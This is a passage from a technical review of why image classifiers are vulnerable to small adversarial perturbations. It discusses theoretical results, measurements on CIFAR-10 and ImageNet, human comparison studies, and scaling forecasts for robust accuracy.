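If half the units are active and the data use 216 of 3,072 dimensions, g is between 0.48 and 0.96. A step of length about 1 to 2 would then cancel a score of 1, if g stayed constant along the way. For comparison, an input whose coordinates are all around 1 has a length of about 55.

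But g may change along the way, because units switch on and off. A second theorem shows how to construct one direction that works for every input in the subspace. The attacker gets this direction by adding up the leftover weights of the units that favour one class and subtracting those of the units that favour the other.

This theorem guarantees little for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 pictures. It requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) ln(m²d), so with 3,072 dimensions it covers networks with at most eight hidden units. If four of the eight units favour each class and two of each four are active, the theorem only guarantees that the necessary change is at most about 48 times the score, which for a score of 1 is almost the length of the input. Melamed and colleagues call the condition on ℓ a limitation of their proof technique, and the values of g suggest that much smaller changes are enough.

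The direction depends on the random starting weights, so two networks initialized separately should have unrelated directions. Leftover weights therefore cannot explain why adversarial examples for one network often fool another.

On flat data, this brittleness is a learning failure. A network could first project each input onto the subspace containing the data. This would remove all sensitivity to the unused directions without changing any of its answers on the data.

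Melamed and colleagues prove that two simpler remedies also reduce this sensitivity:

- *Smaller starting weights.* Standard starting weights have a standard deviation of 1/√d. Reducing it to 1/(d√2) lowers g to at most 1/√d, so that cancelling a moderate score would take a step about as long as the input itself.
- *A penalty on the sum of squared weights.* With step size η and penalty strength λ, every training step multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, it takes about 87,000 steps to bring g down to the same limit.

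Both results limit the slope at the unaltered input but do not guarantee a margin, and they apply only to the unused directions. The team reduced MNIST digits to 32 dimensions and trained three-layer networks on them. Smaller starting weights made these networks harder to fool overall but had almost no effect on attacks that stayed within the 32 dimensions.

Photographs do not fit the assumption exactly. In CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance, and the rest is spread over the other 2,856. Gradient descent changes the weights in those directions, but slowly.

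Melamed and colleagues leave curved data and convolution as open questions. Convolution probably weakens the mechanism. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 weights, and small patches of photographs vary in all 27 directions, so training can change every part of the filter. Also, most image networks are already trained with a penalty on squared weights, yet they are still brittle.

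### How many images a network accepts

Photographs vary in few directions, but a network's classes may extend in nearly every direction. To measure this, Salvatore and colleagues define a class's "perceptual manifold" as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence, including meaningless ones. Localisation concerns only the real pictures of a class.

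To sample this set, they start from random noise and change it step by step to raise the network's confidence, stopping once it passes 90%. They then calculate the variance λ<sub>j</sub> of the samples in each of the D principal directions and estimate the dimension as

(λ<sub>1</sub> + … + λ<sub>D</sub>)² / (λ<sub>1</sub>² + … + λ<sub>D</sub>²)

If the variance is the same in ten directions and zero in all others, the participation ratio is 10. A second estimate uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. It tends to be too low when the true dimension is high.

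| CIFAR-10 images of one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images a standard network accepts | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Images the most robust networks accept | about 250 | about 150 |

The maximum is 3,072. For a standard ImageNet network, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for the photographs.

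Salvatore and colleagues propose that this mismatch causes adversarial examples. If the images that a network accepts as cats fill most of image space, every picture of a dog must be close to one of them. They support the idea with a formula for the distance from a random image to a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre:

average squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

Here R is the effective radius of the ellipsoid, and 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random pixel values, so each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the squared distance. For D = 3,072, they estimate a squared distance of about 500 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions and about 50 for one that extends in all of them.

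Even the lower figure, a squared distance of 50, is too high to explain real attacks. It corresponds to a distance of about 7, while an L∞ attack of size 8/255 moves a picture by at most 1.7. The formula also shows that high dimension alone does not bring an ellipsoid close to a random image. An ellipsoid that extends in all 3,072 dimensions but has an effective radius of only 5 is still about 18 away.

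The main evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks, among which the more robust had perceptual manifolds of lower dimension. Random noise was also farther from the lower-dimensional manifolds. Its squared distance was about 600 for the manifolds of lowest dimension and fell towards zero for those of highest dimension. Distances from photographs followed the same pattern.

The sampling method may produce much of this pattern by itself. Every sample starts as noise that varies equally in all 3,072 directions, and the search stops as soon as the network is confident. A tiny change is enough to make a brittle network confident, so its samples are still almost pure noise and their participation ratio must be close to 3,072. A robust network requires a much larger change, which replaces most of the noise. The participation ratio is therefore partly a measure of how easily the network is fooled.

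Comparisons between networks also show that dimension and robustness are only loosely linked. One network with a robust accuracy of 43.2% had participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, so considerable robustness is possible at high dimension. In a network with 71.1% robust accuracy, the ratio for deer was only 80, and samples from that class looked like deer. Training networks specifically to lower dimension could test whether this makes them robust, but none of the 18 networks was trained this way.

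### The boundary in fifty directions

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundary around photographs more directly. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures, they searched for the direction in which the boundary is closest, then for the closest boundary point at right angles to it, and so on until they had 50 mutually perpendicular directions. The table shows the share of pictures on which a change in a single direction fooled a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network.

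| Training | L2 size of change | First direction | Tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 98% | 89% |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 28% | 4% |
| Adversarial | 1 | 60% | 19% |

For the ordinary network, the decision boundary was almost as close in the tenth direction as in the first. It usually stayed close between the directions too, which contradicts the early idea that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets.

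These measurements also imply that the real boundaries are curved, which the sketch on paper leaves out. A flat boundary is closest in one direction, and every direction at right angles to that one runs parallel to the boundary. A ten-class network has nine boundaries between a picture's class and the others, so flat boundaries could account for at most nine of the 50 directions. Adversarial training moved the boundaries further away and made them flatter.

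Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture did. But both architectures they compared on CIFAR-10 were convolutional, so the comparison does not show whether convolution contributes to brittleness.

### A bright dot and a dark dot

A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so when an object moves, the filters' responses move with it. If the network then averages each response over the whole picture, its answer no longer depends on where the object is. This property, called shift invariance, helps the network recognise objects anywhere in a photograph. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) shows that it can also shrink the margin.

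The simplest dataset has one picture in each class. Both pictures are grey, with a value of 0 in every pixel but one. That pixel is 1 in the first picture and −1 in the second. The pictures are 2 apart, so a fully connected linear classifier, which has a separate weight for every pixel, can give each a margin of 1. An attacker then has to erase the dot to reach the classifier's boundary.

A shift-invariant linear classifier must classify the dot the same way wherever it is. Singla and colleagues use circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge return at the opposite edge. Averaged over all positions, the score for a bright dot depends only on the average weight, so differences between the weights cannot help. The best such classifier gives all pixels the same weight and classifies a picture by its total brightness, which is 1 for the bright dot and −1 for the dark one.

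An attacker can bring the total from 1 to 0 by subtracting 1/d from each of the d pixels. The L2 size of this change is √d × 1/d = 1/√d, so the margin in a 32 × 32 picture is 1/32, or about 0.03. Each pixel changes by only about a thousandth of the dot's height, so the dot looks the same.

Singla and colleagues prove that networks with one hidden layer and no offsets behave the same way on these two pictures in the limit of infinite width. A fully connected network learns a flat boundary with a margin of 1, while a convolutional network that averages its responses learns to use total brightness and has a margin of 1/√d. Ordinary trained networks came close to both values. As on the toy set with noisy copies of two faces, the convolutional network does not learn a robust solution that a linear classifier can represent.

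Shift invariance alone does not force this result. For example, a rule could add the values of the brightest and darkest pixels and answer "bright dot" if the sum is positive. It would give the same answer wherever the dot is. To fool it, an attacker would have to darken the dot and another pixel by 0.5 each, a change with an L2 size of 0.71. No shift-invariant rule can guarantee a larger margin, because a bright dot and a dark dot in different places are only √2 apart.

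For 1,024 pixels, this margin is about 23 times as wide as the one based on total brightness. A convolutional network could compute the rule by taking the maximum of each response over the picture instead of the average. The brittleness therefore comes from the network's design and training, not the data.

Singla and colleagues also tested real images. Their most controlled experiment used a single convolutional layer with 1,000 filters, each the size of an MNIST image, and varied only the padding around the image. A random shift left the prediction unchanged 18% of the time without padding, which makes the network fully connected, and 98% of the time with full padding, but the more shift-invariant versions were less robust.

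Comparisons between standard networks supported the same conclusion. For photographs of house numbers, fully connected networks were less accurate than ResNets on unaltered pictures but more accurate under strong attacks. On ImageNet, AlexNet was the least shift-invariant of the convolutional networks and the most robust. This is weaker evidence, because AlexNet differs from later networks in many other ways. The attacks also took only ten steps, so some networks may be less robust than they appeared.

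Shift invariance can even help. Singla and colleagues built one dataset from waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. Shifting a wave only gives a new mixture of sine and cosine waves that the class already contains. In another dataset, the examples were random vectors at right angles to one another, and their shifts fill the whole space. With 50 examples per class, fooling the networks took these average L2 changes:

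| Data | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Waves | 0.129 | 0.272 |
| Random vectors | 0.113 | 0.033 |

Shifts of the random vectors add dimensions to each class, but they may also bring the classes closer together. To separate these effects, Singla and colleagues gave each class a common component, which set a minimum gap between the classes. They trained only fully connected networks. When the gap was small, the networks became easier to fool as the number of examples, and with it the dimension, rose from 50 to 200, but at the largest gap this increase hardly affected robustness. They tentatively conclude that higher dimension reduces robustness only when it also narrows the gap. This is another reason to doubt that dimension alone is the basic cause of brittleness.

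### Fine detail in the data and in the filters

Attacks on ordinary convolutional networks mostly alter fine detail. We can describe any picture as a sum of waves, in which low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies carry rapid changes from one pixel to the next.

*High-frequency component helps explain the generalization of convolutional neural networks* (Haohan Wang, 2020) attributes the networks' use of fine detail to the data. Wang's team separated CIFAR-10 pictures into low and high frequencies and showed each part to a trained ResNet. For about 600 pictures, the network gave the high-frequency part the same label as the original, although people could hardly recognise anything in it. The network gave the low-frequency part a different label, even though it looked much like the original.

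In Wang's account, fine detail happens to correlate with the labels in any limited collection of photographs. Training reinforces every pattern that lowers the loss, so the network learns both fine detail and visible shapes. Wang explicitly does not claim that networks prefer high frequencies.

*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) does make that claim about convolutional networks. The argument starts from the mathematical fact that a pattern occupying only a few pixels must contain a wide range of frequencies. Small filters therefore always contain some high frequencies, and stacking several layers strengthens the effect.

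To test this, they added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 picture. Each class had its own pattern, confined to low, medium or high frequencies. Every network received the same helpful signal. The table shows the test accuracy of linear networks with three hidden layers, which reach about 35% to 41% without an added pattern.

| Network | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small filters, same weights everywhere | 100% | 94% | 98% |
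| Small filters, separate weights at each position | 100% | 47% | 55% |
| Filters as large as the picture | 100% | 40% | 41% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 46% | 41% |

All the networks used the low-frequency pattern, but only the one with ordinary convolution made full use of the other two. The effect requires both small filters and shared weights, since neither was enough alone. Attacks on these networks likewise contained the most high-frequency change when the network used ordinary convolution.

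The two explanations are compatible. On MNIST, where fine detail does little to identify the digit, Ortega Caro and colleagues found no difference between the architectures. Convolution favours high frequencies only if the data contain useful ones, and the data do not determine how much a network relies on them.

High frequencies are only part of the problem. Adversarially trained networks have smoother filters, which respond less to fine detail. But when Wang's team smoothed the filters of ordinary networks directly, the networks became only slightly more robust. Removing high frequencies from the pictures stopped most attacks, but Wang attributes this to hiding the gradient that the attacks need, not to a gain in robustness.

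### Networks with little or no convolution

Networks without convolution are brittle too, although some may take slightly larger attacks to fool. Vision transformers, for example, cut a picture into patches and combine them through learned comparisons instead of sliding small filters over it. In tests by Singla and colleagues, two transformers kept more of their ImageNet accuracy under attack than two ResNets did. The transformers were also somewhat less shift-invariant.

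Ortega Caro and colleagues found that attacks on transformers contained lower frequencies than attacks on a ResNet. Their attacks still succeeded on at least 99.7% of the pictures for every architecture they tried on CIFAR-10, including transformers and fully connected networks. So none of the networks was robust, but we can't tell from success rates this high which had the widest margins.

The CIFAR-10 results of Yadav and colleagues, by contrast, favour convolution over fully connected networks.

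## Natural photographs: does a robust classifier exist, and can it be learned?

The distribution of photographs is unknown, so the evidence has to be indirect. Researchers have measured distances between photographs of different classes, estimated how much the classes overlap, compared networks with people, and tracked how robustness grows with the amount of training data.

### Gaps between photographs of different classes

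A classifier cannot be fully accurate under attack if images with different labels lie within twice the largest change an attacker can make. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched four image collections for such pairs. The table shows the smallest L∞ distance they found between differently labeled images in each collection, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1.

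| Collection | Usual attack size | Two training pictures | A test and a training picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Some ImageNet classes | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for house numbers and ImageNet leave out a few very noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels. All the gaps are more than twice the attack size. On CIFAR-10, no attack smaller than 0.106, or 27/255, can turn two training pictures of different classes into the same picture.

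Yang and colleagues prove that if possible members of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate under all attacks smaller than r. It gives each input the class of the nearest possible member. They conclude that robust networks lose accuracy because of current training methods, not the data.

The theorem concerns all possible pictures, but the measurements cover only the pictures in the collections. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that close pairs must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. That inference is unsafe in high dimensions, as Sutton and colleagues' example of two overlapping balls in 10,000 dimensions shows. Any two points in a sample of 60,000 would lie about 1.4 apart, which suggests that a classifier could withstand changes of almost 0.7. Yet each point has a possible counterpart in the other class only 0.1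 away, and no classifier beats chance against changes of 0.05. The sample misses these counterparts because the balls contain so many other possible points.

Most photographs of cats probably have no such counterpart among photographs of dogs. Like Pal and colleagues' argument, this conclusion is based on human judgement rather than on the measured gaps.

In 2019, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal used optimal transport, the theory behind Pydi and Jog's matching formula, to calculate the lowest error that any classifier can have under attack. According to Yang and colleagues, work of this kind puts the lowest error on standard image collections at zero for typical attack sizes. This is not independent evidence, because the formula gives zero whenever a collection has no close pairs of opposite classes. Calculating a limit for the distribution itself requires a model of photographs. Fawzi and colleagues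 used an image generator as their model, and the limit they found left trained networks ample room for improvement.

### A limit based on overlapping classes

Zhang and Sun (2024) reach a far more pessimistic result in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. They put the highest possible robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 67.49%, for L∞ attacks of only 2/255. This limit appeared to match progress in certified accuracy, the share of test pictures for which a proof rules out every successful attack of a given size. That share had risen only from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023.

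Their argument starts from uncertain labels. A photograph that looks like a cat may show the back of a dog, and when people relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, more than a third of the pictures had no single agreed label. Zhang and Sun then treat the demand for robustness as if each picture spread its label evenly over its neighbourhood. This blurs the class distributions, and they prove that blurring never reduces the error of the best classifier. To obtain the limit, they subtract two quantities from 100%:

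- the share of inputs within the attacker's reach of the boundary between the blurred classes, and
- the share of the remaining inputs on which the best classifier of the blurred data errs.

The limit from this calculation does not hold for every classifier. Suppose inputs lie evenly along a line divided into equal stripes. Class A has a probability of 51% in every second stripe and 49% in the others, and the attacker can move an input by a tenth of a stripe's width. A fifth of the inputs are then within reach of a boundary, and the best classifier errs on 49% of the rest, so the calculation limits accuracy under attack to 41%. But a classifier that always answers "A" is right on 50% of inputs, and no attack can change its answer. The calculation relies on the classifier keeping every boundary in the blurred data, but a robust classifier can drop some of them.

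Another weakness of the CIFAR-10 estimate is that the overlap between classes may come from the method rather than the photographs. Zhang and Sun estimated each class's density with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every picture and adds up the bumps. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training pictures per class in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so narrow bumps leave almost every new picture with practically no probability under any class, while wide bumps make the classes overlap.

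Zhang and Sun also used a different method to estimate the best classifier's error without an attack, which they put at about 5% or less. The increase to 32.5% under attack therefore reflects both the requirement of robustness and the change of method.

Trained networks already appear to exceed the limit. A network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) kept 76.14% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a network with 87.28% accuracy under L2 attacks of size 0.5. An L∞ change of 2/255 to a CIFAR-10 picture has an L2 size of at most 0.43, so the L2 test covers all such changes. These figures come from attacks, not proofs, so they can only overstate true robustness, as Salvatore and colleagues point out. But for the limit to hold, a better attack would have to succeed on a further 20% of all test pictures, all of them pictures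 on which AutoAttack failed.

### What human vision shows

Many researchers regard people as the best evidence that a robust classifier of photographs exists. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, even call human vision a proof, because people classify images accurately and small changes to an image do not affect their answers.

People are accurate partly by definition, since they supply the labels. Their robustness is also hard to test. Nobody can compute a loss gradient for a person, so experimenters have to show people images altered to fool networks.

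Some of these changes do mislead people. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reviews the earlier experiments. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues found that changes computed against ordinary networks fooled people who had little time to look. In 2023, Gaziv and colleagues found that small L2 changes to ImageNet photographs could fool people, and did so more easily when the changes were computed against a robust network. Extra time did not always help people recognise these pictures. To fool a robust network, an attacker probably has to alter the shapes that people also use.

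AutoAttack, limited to 8/255, fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. In a small test, three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, tried to classify the altered pictures. The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four named the right class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, the original class was no longer recognisable in 727 of the altered pictures.

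Most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network on about 39% of these 727 pictures. So for roughly 280 of the 10,000 test pictures, altering the picture by 8/255 was enough to change the class most people saw, and no classifier that agrees with people can be robust to changes of that size on those pictures. The closest CIFAR-10 training pictures of different classes are 54/255 apart, so gaps between samples overstate how far some pictures can be changed before people see a different class.

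Assuming the three people would have recognised every altered picture that the network got right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. On the same assumption, GPT-4's would be 85.31%. After removing the 727 invalid pictures, the team estimated the network's accuracy at 79.49% and the people's at 96.46%.

These numbers are rough. All three people were members of the research team. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of the 2,629 pictures, so the attack did not cause all their errors. However, the attack targeted the network, and one designed for people might fool them more often. The human figures therefore do not prove that a classifier can reach 90% at 8/255. But people still correctly classified most of the pictures that fooled the network, which is hard to explain if the altered pictures have lost the information that identifies their class.

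### When training examples run short

Even if a robust classifier exists, the training pictures may not contain enough information to find it. Schmidt and colleagues made this argument in 2018 using two round Gaussian clouds centred at θ and −θ. The learner does not know θ, whose d entries are around 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of order d<sup>1/4</sup>. One labelled example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. Prach and Lampert report that a learner needs at least on the order of ε²√d/log d examples to find a classifier that withstands L∞ attacks of size ε.

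The gap arises from noise in the learned weights. A simple learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results, and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights equal θ plus noise. The noise's effects mostly cancel out on an unaltered input, but an attacker can make them add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues explained. More training examples shrink the noise.

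The following figures come from a new calculation for 3,072 coordinates, with entries of 1 or −1 in θ, a noise level of 3.7 and attacks of size 0.5:

| Training examples | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | about 2% |
| 3 | above 99.99% | about 60% |
| 10 | above 99.99% | 99.98% |

Robust learning takes about ten times as much data here, which would make it much harder for photographs but not hopeless. If the noise grows with d<sup>1/4</sup>, where d is the dimension, as Schmidt and colleagues assume, the number of examples needed grows roughly with the square root of d. Learning from colour pictures of 224 × 224 pixels would then take about seven times as many examples as learning from CIFAR-10 pictures.

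Prach and Lampert construct a much harder task. Each input has d − 1 sturdy coordinates, each set to 1 or −1 at random, and these determine the label through a fixed rule. The rule can be any function, so knowing the label of one combination doesn't help predict the others. A last, tiny coordinate has the same sign as the label. A classifier that reads only that sign is perfectly accurate, but an attacker can fool it with a tiny change. Someone who knows the rule can build a classifier that is just as accurate and withstands every change smaller than 1.

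A learner who doesn't know the rule has to see nearly every combination. With 23 coordinates, there are about 4.2 million combinations. A training set the size of CIFAR-10's, with 50,000 examples, covers at most 1.2% of them. A robust learner can only guess on the rest, so its average accuracy under attack stays below 51%. Each additional coordinate doubles the data needed.

This result is compatible with Bubeck and colleagues' proof that relatively few examples are enough for a broad set of tasks, because the number of examples needed depends on how many rules the learner has to choose between. Prach and Lampert allow every conceivable rule. Photographs are surely more regular, since a person who has seen some cats can recognise others.

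A learner that needs exponentially many examples also needs exponential computing time, as Prach and Lampert note. But computing time can be an obstacle even when there are enough examples, as in Bubeck and colleagues' hidden-subspace task. Both papers study artificial tasks, so only experiments can show how much a shortage of examples or computing time matters for classifying photographs.

### How robustness grows with data

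Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks, whose outputs can never change by more than the input does in L2 distance, on parts of CIFAR-10, keeping total computation the same. If the score for the right class leads all others by more than √2 · ε, this proves that no change of size ε to the input can alter the answer. For changes of size 36/255, or 0.14, each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Extra computation on the same data helped much less.

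One of their networks reached 61.7% certified accuracy. At 5 points per doubling, reaching 90% would take nearly six doublings, or about 50 times as much data. The amount needed is probably larger, because progress slows at high accuracy, as it did on MNIST. An L2 size of 0.14 is also small compared with the 1.7 that an L∞ attack of 8/255 can reach.

A fully connected network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training pictures for changes of L2 size 1. This confirms that the gaps Yang and colleagues measured are real for the training set, and that these networks are flexible enough to use them. But the network did far worse on test pictures, so the robustness it learned did not carry over to new ones.

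Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern in adversarially trained networks, which did much better on training pictures than on test pictures, with or without an attack. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training, narrowed this gap for two of the three robust training methods and improved both accuracy and robustness. Part of the gap therefore comes from how the training uses the available pictures.

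A shortage of examples cannot explain all brittleness. Networks trained in the ordinary way on Richardson and Weiss's synthetic faces remained brittle even with a million pictures. Their training did not reward robustness, whereas Prach and Lampert's networks were designed to be robust and still fell short on test pictures. More data seems to help mainly when the training method is already designed to produce robustness.

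### Faint directions in CIFAR-10

To find out why robust networks need more data, Prach and Lampert looked for a real counterpart to the tiny coordinate in their artificial task. They ranked the directions in CIFAR-10 by how much the pictures vary along them, then trained networks on pictures with some of those directions removed.

| Directions kept, out of 3,072 | Share of variance | Test accuracy of an ordinary network |
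|---|---|---|
| The 16 strongest | 72% | 43% |
| All but the 512 strongest | about 2% | about 85% |
| The 1,024 weakest | 0.02% | 39% |

An ordinary network can classify most pictures from detail that makes up a fiftieth of the variance. With only the 16 strongest directions, which contain most of the variance, it could fit the training pictures almost perfectly but generalised poorly. With these 16 and the 2,560 weakest directions, leaving out those in between, an ordinary network reached 86%, but a robust one reached only 35%.

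Prach and Lampert conclude that CIFAR-10 resembles their artificial task, with strong patterns that do not generalise and faint patterns that generalise but that robust classifiers cannot use. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the part of a typical picture that lies in the 1,024 weakest directions has an L2 length of only about 0.2. An attack of size 0.14 can erase most of this part, which supports their conclusion for these directions.

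By the same estimate, however, a typical picture's component in the 2,560 weakest directions has a length of about 2, some 14 times the size of the attack. Faintness alone therefore does not prevent a classifier from using these directions and still resisting attacks this small. The useful patterns might account for only a small part of that length, or the robust networks might have failed to learn them from 50,000 pictures. The L∞ attacks in the usual benchmark can be nearly as large as that length, so faintness matters much more for them.

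The experiment also doesn't show what the directions in between could contribute. They account for about a quarter of the variance, and attacks of the usual size can't erase them. People presumably rely on them heavily when they look at a photograph.

### Robust accuracy in late 2026

RobustBench is a public ranking of robust networks, all tested with AutoAttack. Bunzel analysed its 186 entries in July 2026 and compared them with the most accurate ordinary networks. The table gives the most robust entry for each test. CIFAR-100 is a collection like CIFAR-10, with the same number of pictures divided into 100 classes.

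| Test | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

Robustness still lowers ordinary accuracy, but the size of the loss depends on which ordinary networks are used for comparison. The best ones often have different designs, and some were trained on far more pictures. When Bunzel instead compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a related design, the average loss fell from 12.0 to 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and from 17.9 to 8.5 points on ImageNet. The most robust network against L2 attacks of size 0.5 was 0.17 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, though that counterpart was only a related network. At this attack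 size, robustness may reduce accuracy very little.

Training larger networks on more data has improved robustness on ImageNet. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a transformer with a billion parameters on about a billion captioned pictures from the web. To save computing time, they trained first on small pictures with weak attacks, then briefly on full-sized pictures with stronger attacks. The network reached 71.0% accuracy under L∞ attacks of 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. Its accuracy against L2 attacks, which were not used in training, was about 14 points higher than that of the best earlier networks trained in the same way.

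For CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far scale could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated pictures and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup> + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E remains. The team let B and E depend on how realistic the generated pictures were. Even with perfectly realistic pictures and unlimited computation, the formula predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%.

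The formula helped them find a better balance between network size and data within the range they could test, and their best network reached 73.71%, three percentage points above the previous standard method. But they calculated that training a network to match their estimate of human performance would require about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time roughly 3,000 years, and would be up to a billion times the computation used for their best network.

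The match between the predicted ceiling and the human score of 90.46% is suggestive, but it could be a coincidence. The ceiling is an extrapolation far beyond the data, for one family of convolutional networks and one training method, TRADES. A method that learns more from each picture would have different constants, and the success of generated pictures suggests that such methods are possible. Generators for CIFAR-10 usually learn from its own 50,000 training pictures, so the pictures they produce add little new information. If training on them still makes networks more robust, ordinary adversarial training had not used everything in the original pictures.

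The record on CIFAR-10 has risen by only 1.6 points since then, to 75.28%. The new record holder has the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' network, and its gain comes from an adjustment made after training. RobustBench had no entry newer than 2024 when Bunzel analysed it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study from November, took 17 of its 21 robust ImageNet networks from the ranking as it stood in February 2025. The slow progress fits the forecast, but it may also reflect a lack of large new attempts. The record is still about 15 points below the predicted ceiling, so the ceiling remains untested.
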